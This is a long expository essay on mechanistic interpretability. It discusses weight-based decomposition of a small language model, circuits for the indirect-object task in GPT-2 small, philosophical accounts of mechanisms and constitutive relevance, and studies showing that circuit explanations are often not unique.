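The evidence on feature splitting is more favourable. Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the usual number. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 throughout (counted with a different cutoff from the figure of 10,000), whereas the number of active transcoder latents grew roughly in proportion to the dictionary. VPD discourages splitting because the masks also partly switch on the unneeded variants of a piece, which makes the variants' combined output too large.

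They also compared directions, and found that 57% of the latents in a small per-layer transcoder had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% of the pieces for VPD. The VPD figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because VPD pieces from separate runs seldom match closely at all. Between runs with different random starts, the average cosine similarity of a piece to its nearest counterpart was about 0.5 for the vectors u and v separately, and 0.28 for the rank-one matrix. Ordinary per-layer transcoders scored 0.81, though those trained on the final output scored only 0.44. The number of pieces VPD uses is thus much more consistent than the pieces themselves. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest there may be a whole space of equally good decompositions.

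### Computations spread over attention heads

Weight decomposition differs most from earlier approaches in its treatment of attention. A layer's query matrix stacks together the query matrices of all its heads, so a rank-one piece can read one direction from the residual stream and write to several heads at once. The same holds for keys. Apart from an adjustment for the distance between tokens, the attention score in one head between the current position i and an earlier position j is a sum over pairs of pieces:

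score(i, j) = Σ (v_q · x_i) (u_q · u_k) (v_k · x_j)

Here q is a query piece, k is a key piece, and the middle product uses only that head's coordinates. A pair contributes only if both pieces respond to their inputs and their output vectors overlap in that head.

The model's second layer has what researchers would usually call a previous token head. Bushnaq and colleagues found one query piece and one key piece in that layer that are both needed on more than 96% of tokens. The pair raises attention to recent tokens in several heads. Removing the query piece sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to them, while removing any other query piece had no noticeable effect.

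The supposed previous token head gives only about 60% of its attention to the previous token. The same query piece also combines with a different key piece, which responds to punctuation and line breaks, and together they direct attention to earlier boundaries in the text. So this head takes part in several computations, at least one of which is spread across multiple heads.

Most query and key pieces in this layer have some weight in every head, but that alone is weak evidence, since nothing in the training confines a piece to one head. The removal experiment is better evidence. The spread across heads also varies. For example, a query piece for verbs such as "is" and "seems" interacts with a key piece for "it" mainly in one head, and a little in a second. Each head still applies its own softmax, so the architecture's boundaries still affect what a piece does.

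### One prediction with six pieces or 150

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found the circuit for this prediction by keeping the pieces fixed and learning new importance values for it alone. They needed 150 pieces when an adversary chose what else to remove. The strongest path carries information about being female from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer, and removing a single piece at the end of this path changes the top prediction to "his". Another path detects the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely.

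Without the adversary, six pieces were enough, and they matched the main steps of these two paths almost exactly. Running the model with only these six raised the probability of "her" to 0.895. But when the adversary chose which of the other pieces to keep, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six pieces promote "her" but don't suppress the rest of the network, which would predict other words. The larger circuit was much more robust, but the adversary still lowered the probability to 0.443.

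A circuit defined by sufficiency alone therefore has six parts here, while one that must keep working despite the rest of the network has 150. A person can read the six-part circuit, but Bushnaq and colleagues explain only the main paths of the larger one. Even in the six-part circuit, one part on the "princess" path also responds to scientific text.

The same method found 160 pieces for "The prince lost his", and 95 of them also appear, at the same positions, in the circuit for "princess". Both circuits contain the path from "lost", but only the "princess" circuit contains the path for being female. The six main pieces from the "prince" prompt also made the model predict "his" after "princess", which suggests that the male pronoun is the default.

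Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They picked a piece that is needed on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)", and replaced the vector it writes with one that promotes the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces. For comparison, they trained LoRA adapters, small learned changes to the same matrix. An adapter trained on 947 examples had fewer side effects than the hand edit at the same success rate. One trained on 10 examples did better near the emoticons but worse on other text. The edit shows that the piece has a predictable effect, but Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose a task for which the model has a few dedicated pieces.

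### From pieces to whole parts

A rank-one piece belongs to one matrix, while the mechanism for a stored fact may involve many. To assemble whole parts, Bushnaq and colleagues group pieces that the network tends to need on the same tokens. They return to description length and minimise

cost = Σ sᵢ (log₂ K + α rᵢ)

where K is the number of groups, sᵢ is the number of tokens that need group i, and rᵢ is the group's rank. The term log₂ K is the number of bits it takes to say which group is active, and α sets the price of describing what the group contains.

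Suppose there are 1,024 groups, so naming one takes 10 bits, and two rank-one pieces are each needed on 100 tokens. If the pieces are kept separate, their description length is 2,000 + 200α. If the network always needs them together, merging them reduces this to about 1,000 + 200α. If it never needs them together, merging increases it to about 2,000 + 400α. If it needs both on 50 tokens, the merged group is active on 150 tokens and its description length is about 1,500 + 300α, so merging shortens the description only if α is below 5. In that case, whether the two pieces count as one part or two depends on the α the researcher chooses.

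Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they rarely used the groups because single pieces were already fairly easy to interpret. Their procedure also compares pieces only at the same token position, so a query piece and a key piece that always work together at different positions may never be grouped. Most of what they interpret is therefore smaller than the mechanisms the approach was meant to find.

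### Penalties, scale and outside tests

The strengths of the penalties affect the pieces even before any grouping. If the penalty on importance is too strong, the pieces reproduce the model badly, and if it is too weak, too many of them are active at once. If the penalty on frequency is too weak, there are fewer pieces, each with more unrelated roles. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that they have no general measure of how simple a piece is. They want the shortest description of the computation, including its nonlinear steps, and use a short description of the weights as a stand-in. A different measure of simplicity could give different parts for the same network and data.

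It is also unclear how well VPD would work on larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues studied a model with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. VPD's pieces keep that model's architecture, but the method also needs a second network, trained to predict when each piece is needed. The dimensions given for this network imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model being studied.

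The results for the 67-million-parameter model come from the developers of VPD, three of whom had also developed both earlier methods. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide a partial outside test in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*. They used VPD to replace single matrices in larger models. In its original form, VPD did not reproduce the models' predictions well enough for them to compare circuits, so they had to train it to match the replaced matrix's output instead. Their test differed from the original experiment, which divided a whole model, and they were promoting a competing method.

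Yan and colleagues' method writes a matrix as the product of two sparse matrices, so that each rank-one piece reads from and writes to only a few coordinates. The method needs no second network, and they report that it matched other methods' accuracy with less than 1% of the data. They tested it on single matrices in models with up to 27 billion parameters. NaNA, another method they describe, uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to divide a matrix into perpendicular rank-one pieces. It then ranks the pieces by their contribution to a chosen word. These methods can divide the same weights differently because VPD searches for pieces that are needed for few inputs, Yan and colleagues' method searches for pieces with few connections, and NaNA uses perpendicular pieces.

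VPD's criteria also depend on an assumption Bushnaq and colleagues make, that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Without modularity in this sense, they write, networks "simply couldn't be decomposed into separable functional units". The average of 205 needed pieces out of about 10,000 gives the assumption some support, though keeping only those pieces made the model noticeably worse. In the two-by-two example, the division worked because the inputs were (1, 1) and (1, −1). If inputs had pointed equally often in every direction, nearly all of them would have needed both pieces, however we had divided the matrix.

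## Parts as relative to the purpose of an explanation

Behavioural circuits, groups of neurons, dictionaries and weight components all depend on researchers' choices, such as which score to measure, how many latents to train or how heavily to penalise complexity. Pluralists think better methods won't remove these choices, because a network has parts only in relation to a question about it. Realists reply that a trained network has a structure of its own, which an explanation can get right or wrong. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, mechanistic interpretability rests on the belief that networks have a mechanistic description that people can understand. Both sides can accept this belief, since it leaves open whether there is only one such description.

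### Mechanisms and what they explain

Philosophers who study explanation in biology have made the best-developed case for pluralism. Many of them now define a mechanism for a phenomenon as parts whose activities and interactions are together responsible for the phenomenon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015), every mechanism is therefore a mechanism for some phenomenon, and relevance to that phenomenon determines the mechanism's boundaries.

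Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, use the example of a roundworm that backs up when something touches its head. Biologists know all the worm's neurons and connections, but the worm as a whole has no single mechanism. It has a mechanism for backing up, which runs from touch-sensitive neurons to motor neurons and muscles, and other mechanisms for the other things it does. Even a stopped clock has parts only because we first think of it running and then ask what contributes to its running.

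By the same reasoning, GPT-2 small has one circuit for choosing the indirect object and another for continuing a range of years, but there is no list of its circuits that is independent of any behaviour, even if we have all the weights. Millière and Buckner point out in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks* that one could write out a whole language model as a single enormous mathematical function, but the result would be useless for explaining what the model does in a particular context. An explanation has to select from the full description, and for a pluralist the question being asked determines what to select.

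### Mutual manipulability

In 2007 Carl Craver proposed a test, *mutual manipulability*, for whether a component belongs to a mechanism. It has three conditions:

- the component is part of the system;
- some change to what the component does changes what the system does;
- some change to what the system does changes what the component does.

The last two must hold in the conditions relevant to the request for an explanation.

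An S-inhibition head in the indirect-object circuit passes this test. These heads reduce the name movers' attention to the repeated name. The head is part of GPT-2 small, and ablating it makes the name movers attend more to "John", which weakens the model's preference for "Mary". If we change the sentence so that Mary gives the drink, the model answers "John" instead, and the head's signal changes too.

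*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises Baumgartner and Casini's objection to the third condition. The test assumes that we can change the whole behaviour and the part independently, but the behaviour includes the part's activity. Craver and colleagues now treat the phenomenon as a process from an input to an output, and say that a component belongs to the mechanism if it lies on a causal path between the two. This account suits language models well, because researchers can change the prompt and observe the head, or change the head and observe the logits, without having to change a whole independently of its parts.

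A harder problem is that background conditions can also pass. Suppose a model handles English and French, and one of its heads writes the same vector on every English prompt. Later layers need this vector to process English at all. Ablating the head ruins the choice between "Mary" and "John", and giving the model a French prompt changes what the head writes. The head also lies on a causal path from the prompt to the logits. Yet most people would call it a precondition for choosing the right name, rather than part of how the model chooses.

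We can exclude the head by considering only English prompts, because changing the names in them doesn't alter its output. But choosing those prompts means deciding what we want to explain. The head is background if we want to explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "John", but it is an obvious part of the answer if we want to explain why the model outputs "Mary" rather than "Marie". A vector that is the same on every possible prompt would fail the third condition whichever question we asked, but few signals are that constant.

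Another gap in the test is that its first condition assumes we already have candidate parts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* describes a network as a graph whose nodes are components "at some level of granularity", and mutual manipulability does not determine the level. The S-inhibition head passes the test, but so does a pair made up of that head and an irrelevant one, because changing the pair changes the answer and changing the names changes the pair. Couch (2011), in *Mechanisms and constitutive relevance*, proposes an alternative based on J. L. Mackie's theory of causation, in which a cause is an indispensable member of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the effect. Such a requirement would exclude the irrelevant head but keep the language head, which is as indispensable as any other.

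Craver and colleagues offer their test only as sufficient evidence that something is a part, so failing it proves little. For example, the backup name movers might fail the test while the regular ones are working, because the backups take over only when the regular ones stop.

### Levels that nest and divisions that conflict

Williams and colleagues apply this philosophy to feature splitting in sparse autoencoders. Researchers see splitting as a fault because they assume that one dictionary must be the true one. Without that assumption, a broad latent and the narrower ones it splits into may all be good descriptions. Likewise, a biologist can treat a neuron's firing as one event or explain it by the opening and closing of ion channels, and neither level is more real than the other.

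Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. The best decomposition may depend on whether the aim is to control a model's outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

The comparison with biology works best when one description is a finer version of another. Ion channels are parts of neurons, so an account of the channels doesn't compete with an account of the neuron's firing. Dictionaries do not always nest like this. When absorption occurs, one dictionary has a latent for mathematics and another has a latent for mathematics except algebra. Williams and colleagues allow for models that overlap without nesting, but the second latent is the wrong part for detecting mathematics, because it misses every text about algebra. Pluralism is therefore a better defence of splitting than of absorption. And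 if researchers name the purpose only after seeing which division they got, they can defend any division by choosing a purpose that suits it.

### An explanation already in the network

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) defend the realist view that a network which generalises contains an implicit explanation of its outputs, and that researchers can extract it. They call this the *ur-explanation*, meaning the ideal account of the network's behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned.

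Their argument adapts one that the philosopher Hilary Putnam made for science. If relativity were nowhere near true, it would be a miracle that satellite navigation based on it works. Applied to networks, the argument runs as follows:

1. Networks make accurate predictions about data they have never seen.
2. This would be a miracle if their representations and computations did not correspond, at least roughly, to structure in the world.
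3. So successful networks do represent real things, and their computations over these representations explain their outputs.
4. If a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer, and those activations are real representations, it would be another miracle if the explanation did not roughly match the ur-explanation.

An activation represents a property only if it carries information about that property and the network uses the information. It must also be possible to patch in an activation from elsewhere and make the network process an input as if it had the property when it doesn't.

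Ayonrinde and Jaburi define how well an explanation fits a network more strictly than by comparing outputs. Suppose an explanation implies that layer i should have activations sᵢ, while the network has xᵢ. The explanation is *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that sᵢ is close to xᵢ at every layer, over a stated set of inputs. Two researchers who agree on the inputs and on how to measure closeness can determine which of their explanations fits better, whatever their purposes.

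The fourth step is the weakest, because success isn't surprising when the method has searched for it. Pruning, for example, produced a circuit for a nonsense rule that the model had never learned. Matching activations isn't enough either. The cross-layer transcoder's lookup table matched both layers of its network but led to a wrong prediction about an intervention. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also say that an explanation should match the network's causal structure at each stage, which would rule out the lookup table. Checking for that match requires interventions.

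They also claim that the ur-explanation is unique, but their argument doesn't establish this. Suppose a layer's activation vector is (3, 1). One researcher describes it as 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1), and another as 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1). Both descriptions fit the vector perfectly, but they disagree about which directions are the parts. The definition compares whole layers, so an explanation can match a layer without dividing it correctly.

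A complete record of the network's calculation on an input would fit perfectly, but Ayonrinde and Jaburi reject such records as explanations because they are neither concise nor illuminating. So fit alone does not select the best explanation, and they accept that the best one depends on the interpreter. People start with different concepts, and they need different levels of precision depending on whether they want to steer a model roughly or guarantee that it is safe. Even an SAE, which seems to find features from the data alone, assumes that features are sparse and linear. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's realism is therefore the claim that there is something for explanations to be right about, which is easier to defend than the claim that there is a single correct list of parts.

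Their own example of a faithful explanation, the 2023 account of the network that does modular addition, supports this. Later work revised the account of the steps inside the network's MLP block. Evidently, there was still a fact about the neurons to discover, which supports realism. But the first account had already passed strong tests, so those tests did not show that it had the right intermediate steps.

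Kästner and Crook's *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability* offers a way to combine the two views by looking for robust patterns that underlie a system's behaviour and are relevant to the investigator's goals. CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label saying "phone" on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name, which made the mistake easy to explain. Concern about safety is a good reason to single out these neurons, but they respond to written names whether or not anyone is concerned.

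### From relevance to role

Even if patterns are real and purposes select among them, researchers still need to know when the evidence supports a proposed part. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* treats the choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis to test. For instance, if one unit seems to carry some information, a researcher should check whether the rest of the network carries it too. Neuroscientists could still read task variables from the prefrontal cortex after excluding all the neurons that were individually selective for those variables.

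The paper also distinguishes causal relevance from causal role, which helps with background conditions. Briefly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same region the bird recovers its song. The immediate effect comes from disturbing downstream circuits. The region meets the second condition of mutual manipulability, but it would be wrong to conclude that the region produces the song.

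To establish a head's role, a researcher has to predict which later quantities an intervention on it will change and which it won't. If we give the S-inhibition head its activation from a sentence in which Mary is the repeated name, the model should move towards "John". If we give the language head its activation from a French sentence, the model should move towards French words, without preferring either person. Both heads are relevant to the answer "Mary", but only the first helps determine which person the model names.

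The final step is to look for what stays the same when the training, task or model size changes. The paper cites evidence that a circuit's algorithm can stay fairly constant while the heads that implement it change. Separately trained SAEs can also learn different latents that span the same subspace. In such cases, the algorithm or the subspace is a better candidate for the part than the heads or latents. However, a description can also be stable because it is vague, such as "it finds the right name", which is true of every model that does the task.

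### Wrong descriptions and identical parts

Even if parts depend on purpose, a description of them can still be wrong, because the purpose determines only which question the description should answer. The pronoun circuits that relied on a shortcut failed on new kinds of prompt, and the transcoder's lookup table failed under an intervention. Neither is a correct account of what the original network does, whatever the researcher's purpose, though either might be good enough for a researcher who only wanted to reproduce the network's outputs on familiar inputs.

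A realist has to say what would show that two researchers have found the same part. Suppose both study the same network, and each reports a direction that carries the position of the repeated name. Removing either direction lowers the score by 2 points, and so does removing both. They may have found the same part or two successive steps on one path. To find out, we can change each direction in turn and see whether the other changes. If they are successive steps, changing the earlier one will affect the later one, but not the reverse. If they are the same part, changing either will change the other and have the same effects on everything downstream, including on inputs that neither researcher used. Directions that only partly overlap will give intermediate results, so identity may be a matter of degree.

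Glennan (1996), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, proposed a stricter standard. A part should be real independently of its place in the mechanism, so that one could in principle remove it and study it in another context. The encyclopedia suggests that this may be too strong for the short-lived parts of some biochemical mechanisms. It may also be too strong for neural networks, where a direction has no effect unless later layers use it. A weaker standard would require a part to do the same job in more than one circuit. Induction heads come close to meeting this standard, since they help to continue repeated sequences and to detect a repeated name.

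Researchers comparing two networks cannot match directions by their coordinates. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an *alignment* as a mapping between two causal graphs that preserves the meaningful causal relations between their variables. The graphs can be interpretations, which are much smaller than the networks they explain, so two networks could share an interpretation without sharing any heads or neurons. Vague interpretations are easy to align, so a claim that two networks share a mechanism should also predict that they make the same mistakes. The extra sentence about Mary made GPT-2 small more likely to choose "John", and it should have the same effect on another model if that model also finds the answer by eliminating the repeated name.

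## Does the evidence pick out one circuit?

Suppose a network's output is the larger of two signals, a and b, and both equal 1 on the input we are studying. Replacing either signal with 0 leaves the output at 1, but replacing both reduces it to 0. Signal a alone is therefore a faithful circuit, and it is minimal because removing a would leave nothing in the circuit. The same is true of b alone. Two researchers could correctly apply the same definition to the same network and report circuits with no part in common.

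Their findings also depend on the direction of the test. If they start from the normal run and remove one signal at a time, neither seems to matter. If they start with both signals at 0 and restore one at a time, each restores the whole output. But in a network whose output is the smaller of the two signals, removing either signal eliminates the output, and restoring only one has no effect. Bayat Makou and colleagues note the same contrast between circuits whose parts work in parallel and those whose parts work in series.

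We know everything about this network because we have its formula. The ambiguity arises because we ask for the smallest sufficient subgraph when there are two. As with any duplicated mechanism, the completeness ratio would show that a circuit with only one of the signals is incomplete, while the circuit with both would fail the simple test of minimality.

### Backup heads and self-repair

GPT-2 small has backup name mover heads, which take over when a researcher ablates the regular ones. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) similarly reported that when language models recall facts, ablating one attention layer causes another to increase its effect on the output.

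*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this compensation by comparing each head's direct contribution to a logit with the change in that logit after resampling ablation. If a head contributes 2 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.5, the rest of the model has made up 1.5. Across a million tokens, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed some self-repair, but it was incomplete. Part of this self-repair comes from normalisation rather than from other heads.

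Signals a and b are both on in the normal run, whereas a backup head does little until someone intervenes. We can therefore still say that the regular name movers produce the answer and that the backups merely could. We can't make this distinction when several pathways are active together. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite a 2024 study of Llama-2 7B in which parallel pathways wrote the answer at the same time while the model reasoned step by step.

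### Every explanation of a small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether explanations are *identifiable*, meaning that only one explanation meets a fixed set of criteria. They studied networks small enough to check every possible circuit. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

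They searched in two directions. In one, they ran every subgraph as a network of its own and kept those that made no errors. They then tried to interpret each neuron in a subgraph as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into a range that means 0 and a range that means 1. In the other, they started from an algorithm and looked for neurons that matched its intermediate variables under every interchange intervention. Neither direction led to a single explanation:

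- 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly;
- each circuit had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations, or 45,543 in total;
- they tried two algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly;
- the algorithms matched in many places, with 159 perfect mappings onto the neurons between them.

In a second XOR network, which has 59 perfect circuits, one neuron has several interpretations. Its activation was lowest when the two inputs differed, higher when both were 0, and highest when both were 1. If we count activations above 0.151 as 1 and the rest as 0, the neuron detects that the inputs are equal. If we raise the threshold to 0.397, it detects that both inputs are 1. Either reading fits the rest of the circuit if we choose suitable gates for the other neurons. Other interpretations differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of signals that never occurs.

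The counts are enormous partly because of the search rules. Méloux and colleagues allowed descriptions to give this neuron only two values, whereas three would cover both readings. They required circuits to be sufficient but didn't require them to be minimal, so a circuit and a larger one that contains it could both count. Apart from added noise, XOR also has only four combinations of inputs, so there are few chances to refute an interpretation. The number of explanations fell when they trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, but adding gates beyond four didn't noticeably reduce it further.

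Even so, when they varied the size of the hidden layers, fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Enlarging each hidden layer from two neurons to five raised the median number of interpreted circuits from 38 to 910,000. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. Its last few layers, which had ten neurons in total, contained 3,209 circuits that worked when given the earlier layers' activations.

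### When the mapping does the work

Méloux and colleagues matched algorithms to groups of neurons, but causal abstraction also lets researchers transform the activations first and look for the algorithm's variables in the result. Distributed alignment search normally allows only rotations and similar linear transformations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that without such a limit, almost any algorithm for a task matches any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that in each layer, different inputs produce different activation vectors, and every possible output has some vector that leads to it.

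Suppose, for example, that a model computes 1 + 2 + 3 without ever adding the first two numbers. If its activations are different for every problem, a sufficiently flexible mapping can label the vector for this problem "intermediate sum 3". When the experimenter changes the label to 9, the mapping can translate it back into a vector that makes the model answer 12. The interchange intervention succeeds only because the mapping adds the first two numbers itself.

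The theorem guarantees only that such a mapping exists, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn some. They mapped an algorithm for the indirect-object task onto Pythia language models. The algorithm's one variable records the order in which the names appear. With a nonlinear mapping, the models matched the algorithm perfectly on new examples, even when they had random weights and could not do the task. In the model whose training they followed, linear mappings came close to a perfect match only at the end of training. A high score is therefore weak evidence unless the same kind of mapping scores much lower on an untrained network. Flexible mappings can still fail in practice. In a simpler task, one algorithm matched only about half the time under every mapping, probably because even the nonlinear one was too small.

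The natural reply is to restrict the mappings. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) relates the problem to an older one in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system performs a computation if some mapping takes its states to the computation's states and preserves the transitions. Many philosophers then came to think this was far too permissive because of "triviality arguments". Geiger and colleagues think the best way to decide which mappings to allow is to ask which explanations generalise and predict.

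One of their examples shows that even a simple relabelling can change which parts a circuit appears to have. One circuit checks whether inputs 1 and 2 are equal and whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal, and then whether the two results agree. Another circuit makes the first check but computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, so it has no variable for whether inputs 3 and 4 are equal. But we can define that variable as "the result of the first check agrees with the final answer", which gives the second circuit the same structure as the first.

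Allowing only linear mappings does not entirely solve the problem. *Parasite Features* (2026) found that some linear mappings connect causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable a researcher is looking for. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations are more restrictive, but they did not recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible mappings.

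### Alternative circuits in GPT-2 small

No one can check every circuit in a language model, but researchers can search for alternatives. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, learned one circuit for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, then learned a second with a penalty for reusing the first one's edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96. Each chose the right name on every prompt when all other edges were zero-ablated. After 20 such searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit.

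Chen and colleagues' results do not quite establish their conclusion that the normal model contains several mechanisms for the task, all active at once. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model chooses the right name only 46% of the time. The second circuit evidently cannot take over as signal b can when we remove signal a. Either the second circuit needs the 96 edges it shares with the first, or the rest of the model interferes with it.

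They also found a circuit of three edges that was right on 86.7% of prompts. It runs from the input through the first MLP block to the values of one late attention head, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classified that head as a negative name mover, which normally lowers the correct name's logit. In the three-edge circuit the head receives nothing to guide its attention, so it presumably attends equally to every word. It would then lower the logit of the repeated name twice and that of the other name, which is the correct one, only once. If so, the circuit gets the right answer by a method the full model may not use.

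### All subsets of 12 neurons

In a demonstration from Cammarata's essay on the clarity of neurons, removing 18 neurons from Qwen3-32B changes its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers has little effect. In a single-author preprint, *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asks how many neurons in such a group are necessary. Yavuz chose new groups in smaller models rather than testing the original 18.

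The questions took two steps to answer. For example, "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" has the intermediate answer Simba and the final answer Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and tested all 4,096 subsets of them. Each test replaced the activations of the neurons in the subset with their activations on a simpler question, here "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" Yavuz counted the answer as changed when the logit for "Simba" rose above the logit for "Scar".

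| Model | Questions where the full group changes the answer | Smallest subset that does so for the Lion King question | Of the questions where the full group works, those with two subsets that each work and share no neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 10 of 11 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 10 of 11 | 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 8 of 10 | 7 | 7 of 8 |

Twelve random neurons never changed an answer. Yavuz identified the separate subsets by comparing logits and did not check what text the models would generate.

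The neurons' effects mostly added up, so two separate subsets could each change the answer just by having a large enough total effect. They need not be duplicates of one mechanism. Suppose "Scar" leads by 2.5 logits and six neurons can each reduce the lead by 1. Any three of them will change the answer, so two sets with no neuron in common can each do it. If the lead is 5.5, all six are needed. Consistent with this explanation, Yavuz found separate subsets for 13 of 15 questions where the lead was below 4 logits, but for only 4 of 13 where it was larger. Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the data, so the contrast needs confirmation.

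In another experiment, a group of neurons passed the usual checks but didn't seem to carry any information about the question. Qwen3-0.6B chose between two possible answers to questions about capital cities. Zero-ablating 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while ablating random neurons had no effect. The neurons' effects were almost perfectly additive, and ablating the group had a similar effect on rephrased and new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions, the lead hardly changed.

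Those activations were nearly the same for every question, so there was no sign that the neurons represented any particular city. Like the head that writes the same vector on every English prompt, they seem to contribute the same background whatever the answer is. Resampling ablation showed this, but comparing the group with random neurons could not have.

### Seven analytic choices

Miller and colleagues found that the score of a fixed circuit depends on how researchers test it. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, another single-author preprint, asks how much the circuit itself changes when researchers make different reasonable choices. Mahale varied seven of them for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small:

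- the quantity that the discovery method optimises;
- the ablation method;
- the altered inputs;
- the score;
- the rule for how many edges to keep;
- the prompt template;
- the sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation. Of the 15,840 combinations of options, 7,561 produced a circuit that met the rule for size. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their edges, though this is well above chance. About 48% of the circuits lay mainly in the early layers and 44% mainly in the late layers, so the two groups would support opposite claims about where the model does the task. Some of this disagreement is due to size. Among circuits with the same number of edges, 27% of pairs differed in whether they lay mainly in the early, middle or late layers, compared with 38% for random circuits.

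The differences would matter less if the circuits behaved alike, as Bayat Makou and colleagues found for circuits discovered on tokens of different frequency. Mahale therefore checked which prompts each circuit got right. Two circuits agreed on about 60% of prompts on average, but that is close to what their accuracies would produce by chance. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015, so by this measure the circuits are not interchangeable.

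But the smallest circuits were right only 51% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two names, so they are poor candidates for the circuit. The largest were right on about 95% of prompts and agreed with each other on 92%, so their low kappa means mainly that they made their few mistakes on different prompts. Mahale studied only one model and one task, and had not yet run a planned replication on Pythia-160m.

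### Families, recurring parts and stricter criteria

One response is to report a family of circuits. For the network that outputs the larger of two signals, the family is "a or b", which shows that neither signal is necessary. With a group of 12 neurons, a researcher can test every subset to find the whole family. Yavuz recommends reporting how many subsets of each size work and how close the model was to changing its answer. With 32,000 edges there are far too many subsets to test, so any reported family is only a sample. Mahale proposes that a claim should go into regulatory documents only if a large enough share of reasonable analyses support it. The loosest standard Mahale considered requires 80%, but only 41% of analyses supported the most common claim about the indirect-object circuit.

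Another response is to keep only the parts that recur in every circuit. This fails for a and b, because the two circuits share no parts. It worked better for Chen and colleagues, who found 11 recurring edges that were enough to choose the right name on more than 90% of prompts. But when they separated the prompts by the order of the names, they found good circuits for each order that contained none of the three edges in the smallest circuit. A part can also recur because it is involved in almost everything the network does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole components were consistent within a task, but that circuits for unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to their task but less consistent. *Certified Circuits* (2026) tries to guarantee that a circuit will stay the same when the examples change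 slightly.

Stricter criteria can leave fewer candidates. Méloux and colleagues doubt that simplicity is enough on its own, because it seems arbitrary to reject a quite different explanation for needing one more node. They suggest that an explanation should also account for whatever it leaves out. Requiring circuits to match more of the model's behaviour can also reduce the number. Chen and colleagues trained circuits with an edge-pruning method. When they trained the circuits only to choose the right name, the least similar pair shared 6% of their edges, compared with 34% when they trained them to match all the model's output probabilities.

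A sufficiently exact question can even have a unique answer. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of attention heads that carries the answer in the indirect-object task. They patched in the heads' activations from another prompt and counted how often the model gave that prompt's answer. They tested GPT-2 small and five models with the same architecture that differed only in their random starting values. In each of the five, exactly one pair among the 144 heads passed the chosen threshold. In GPT-2 small no pair passed, and the smallest set that did had three heads.

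This uniqueness depends on the choice of heads as units and on the threshold. When He and colleagues set the threshold at 95% success, some of the five models needed three heads instead of two. Results near a threshold also take more interventions to confirm, because the number required grows with the inverse square of the distance from it. Confirming a success rate one percentage point above the threshold takes roughly 25 times as many interventions as confirming one five points above.

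### When to accept several explanations

Those who accept more than one explanation of a network can cite a parallel in physics. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which start from different basic quantities but make the same predictions. If a researcher only wants to predict or control a network, it may not matter which of several successful explanations they use.

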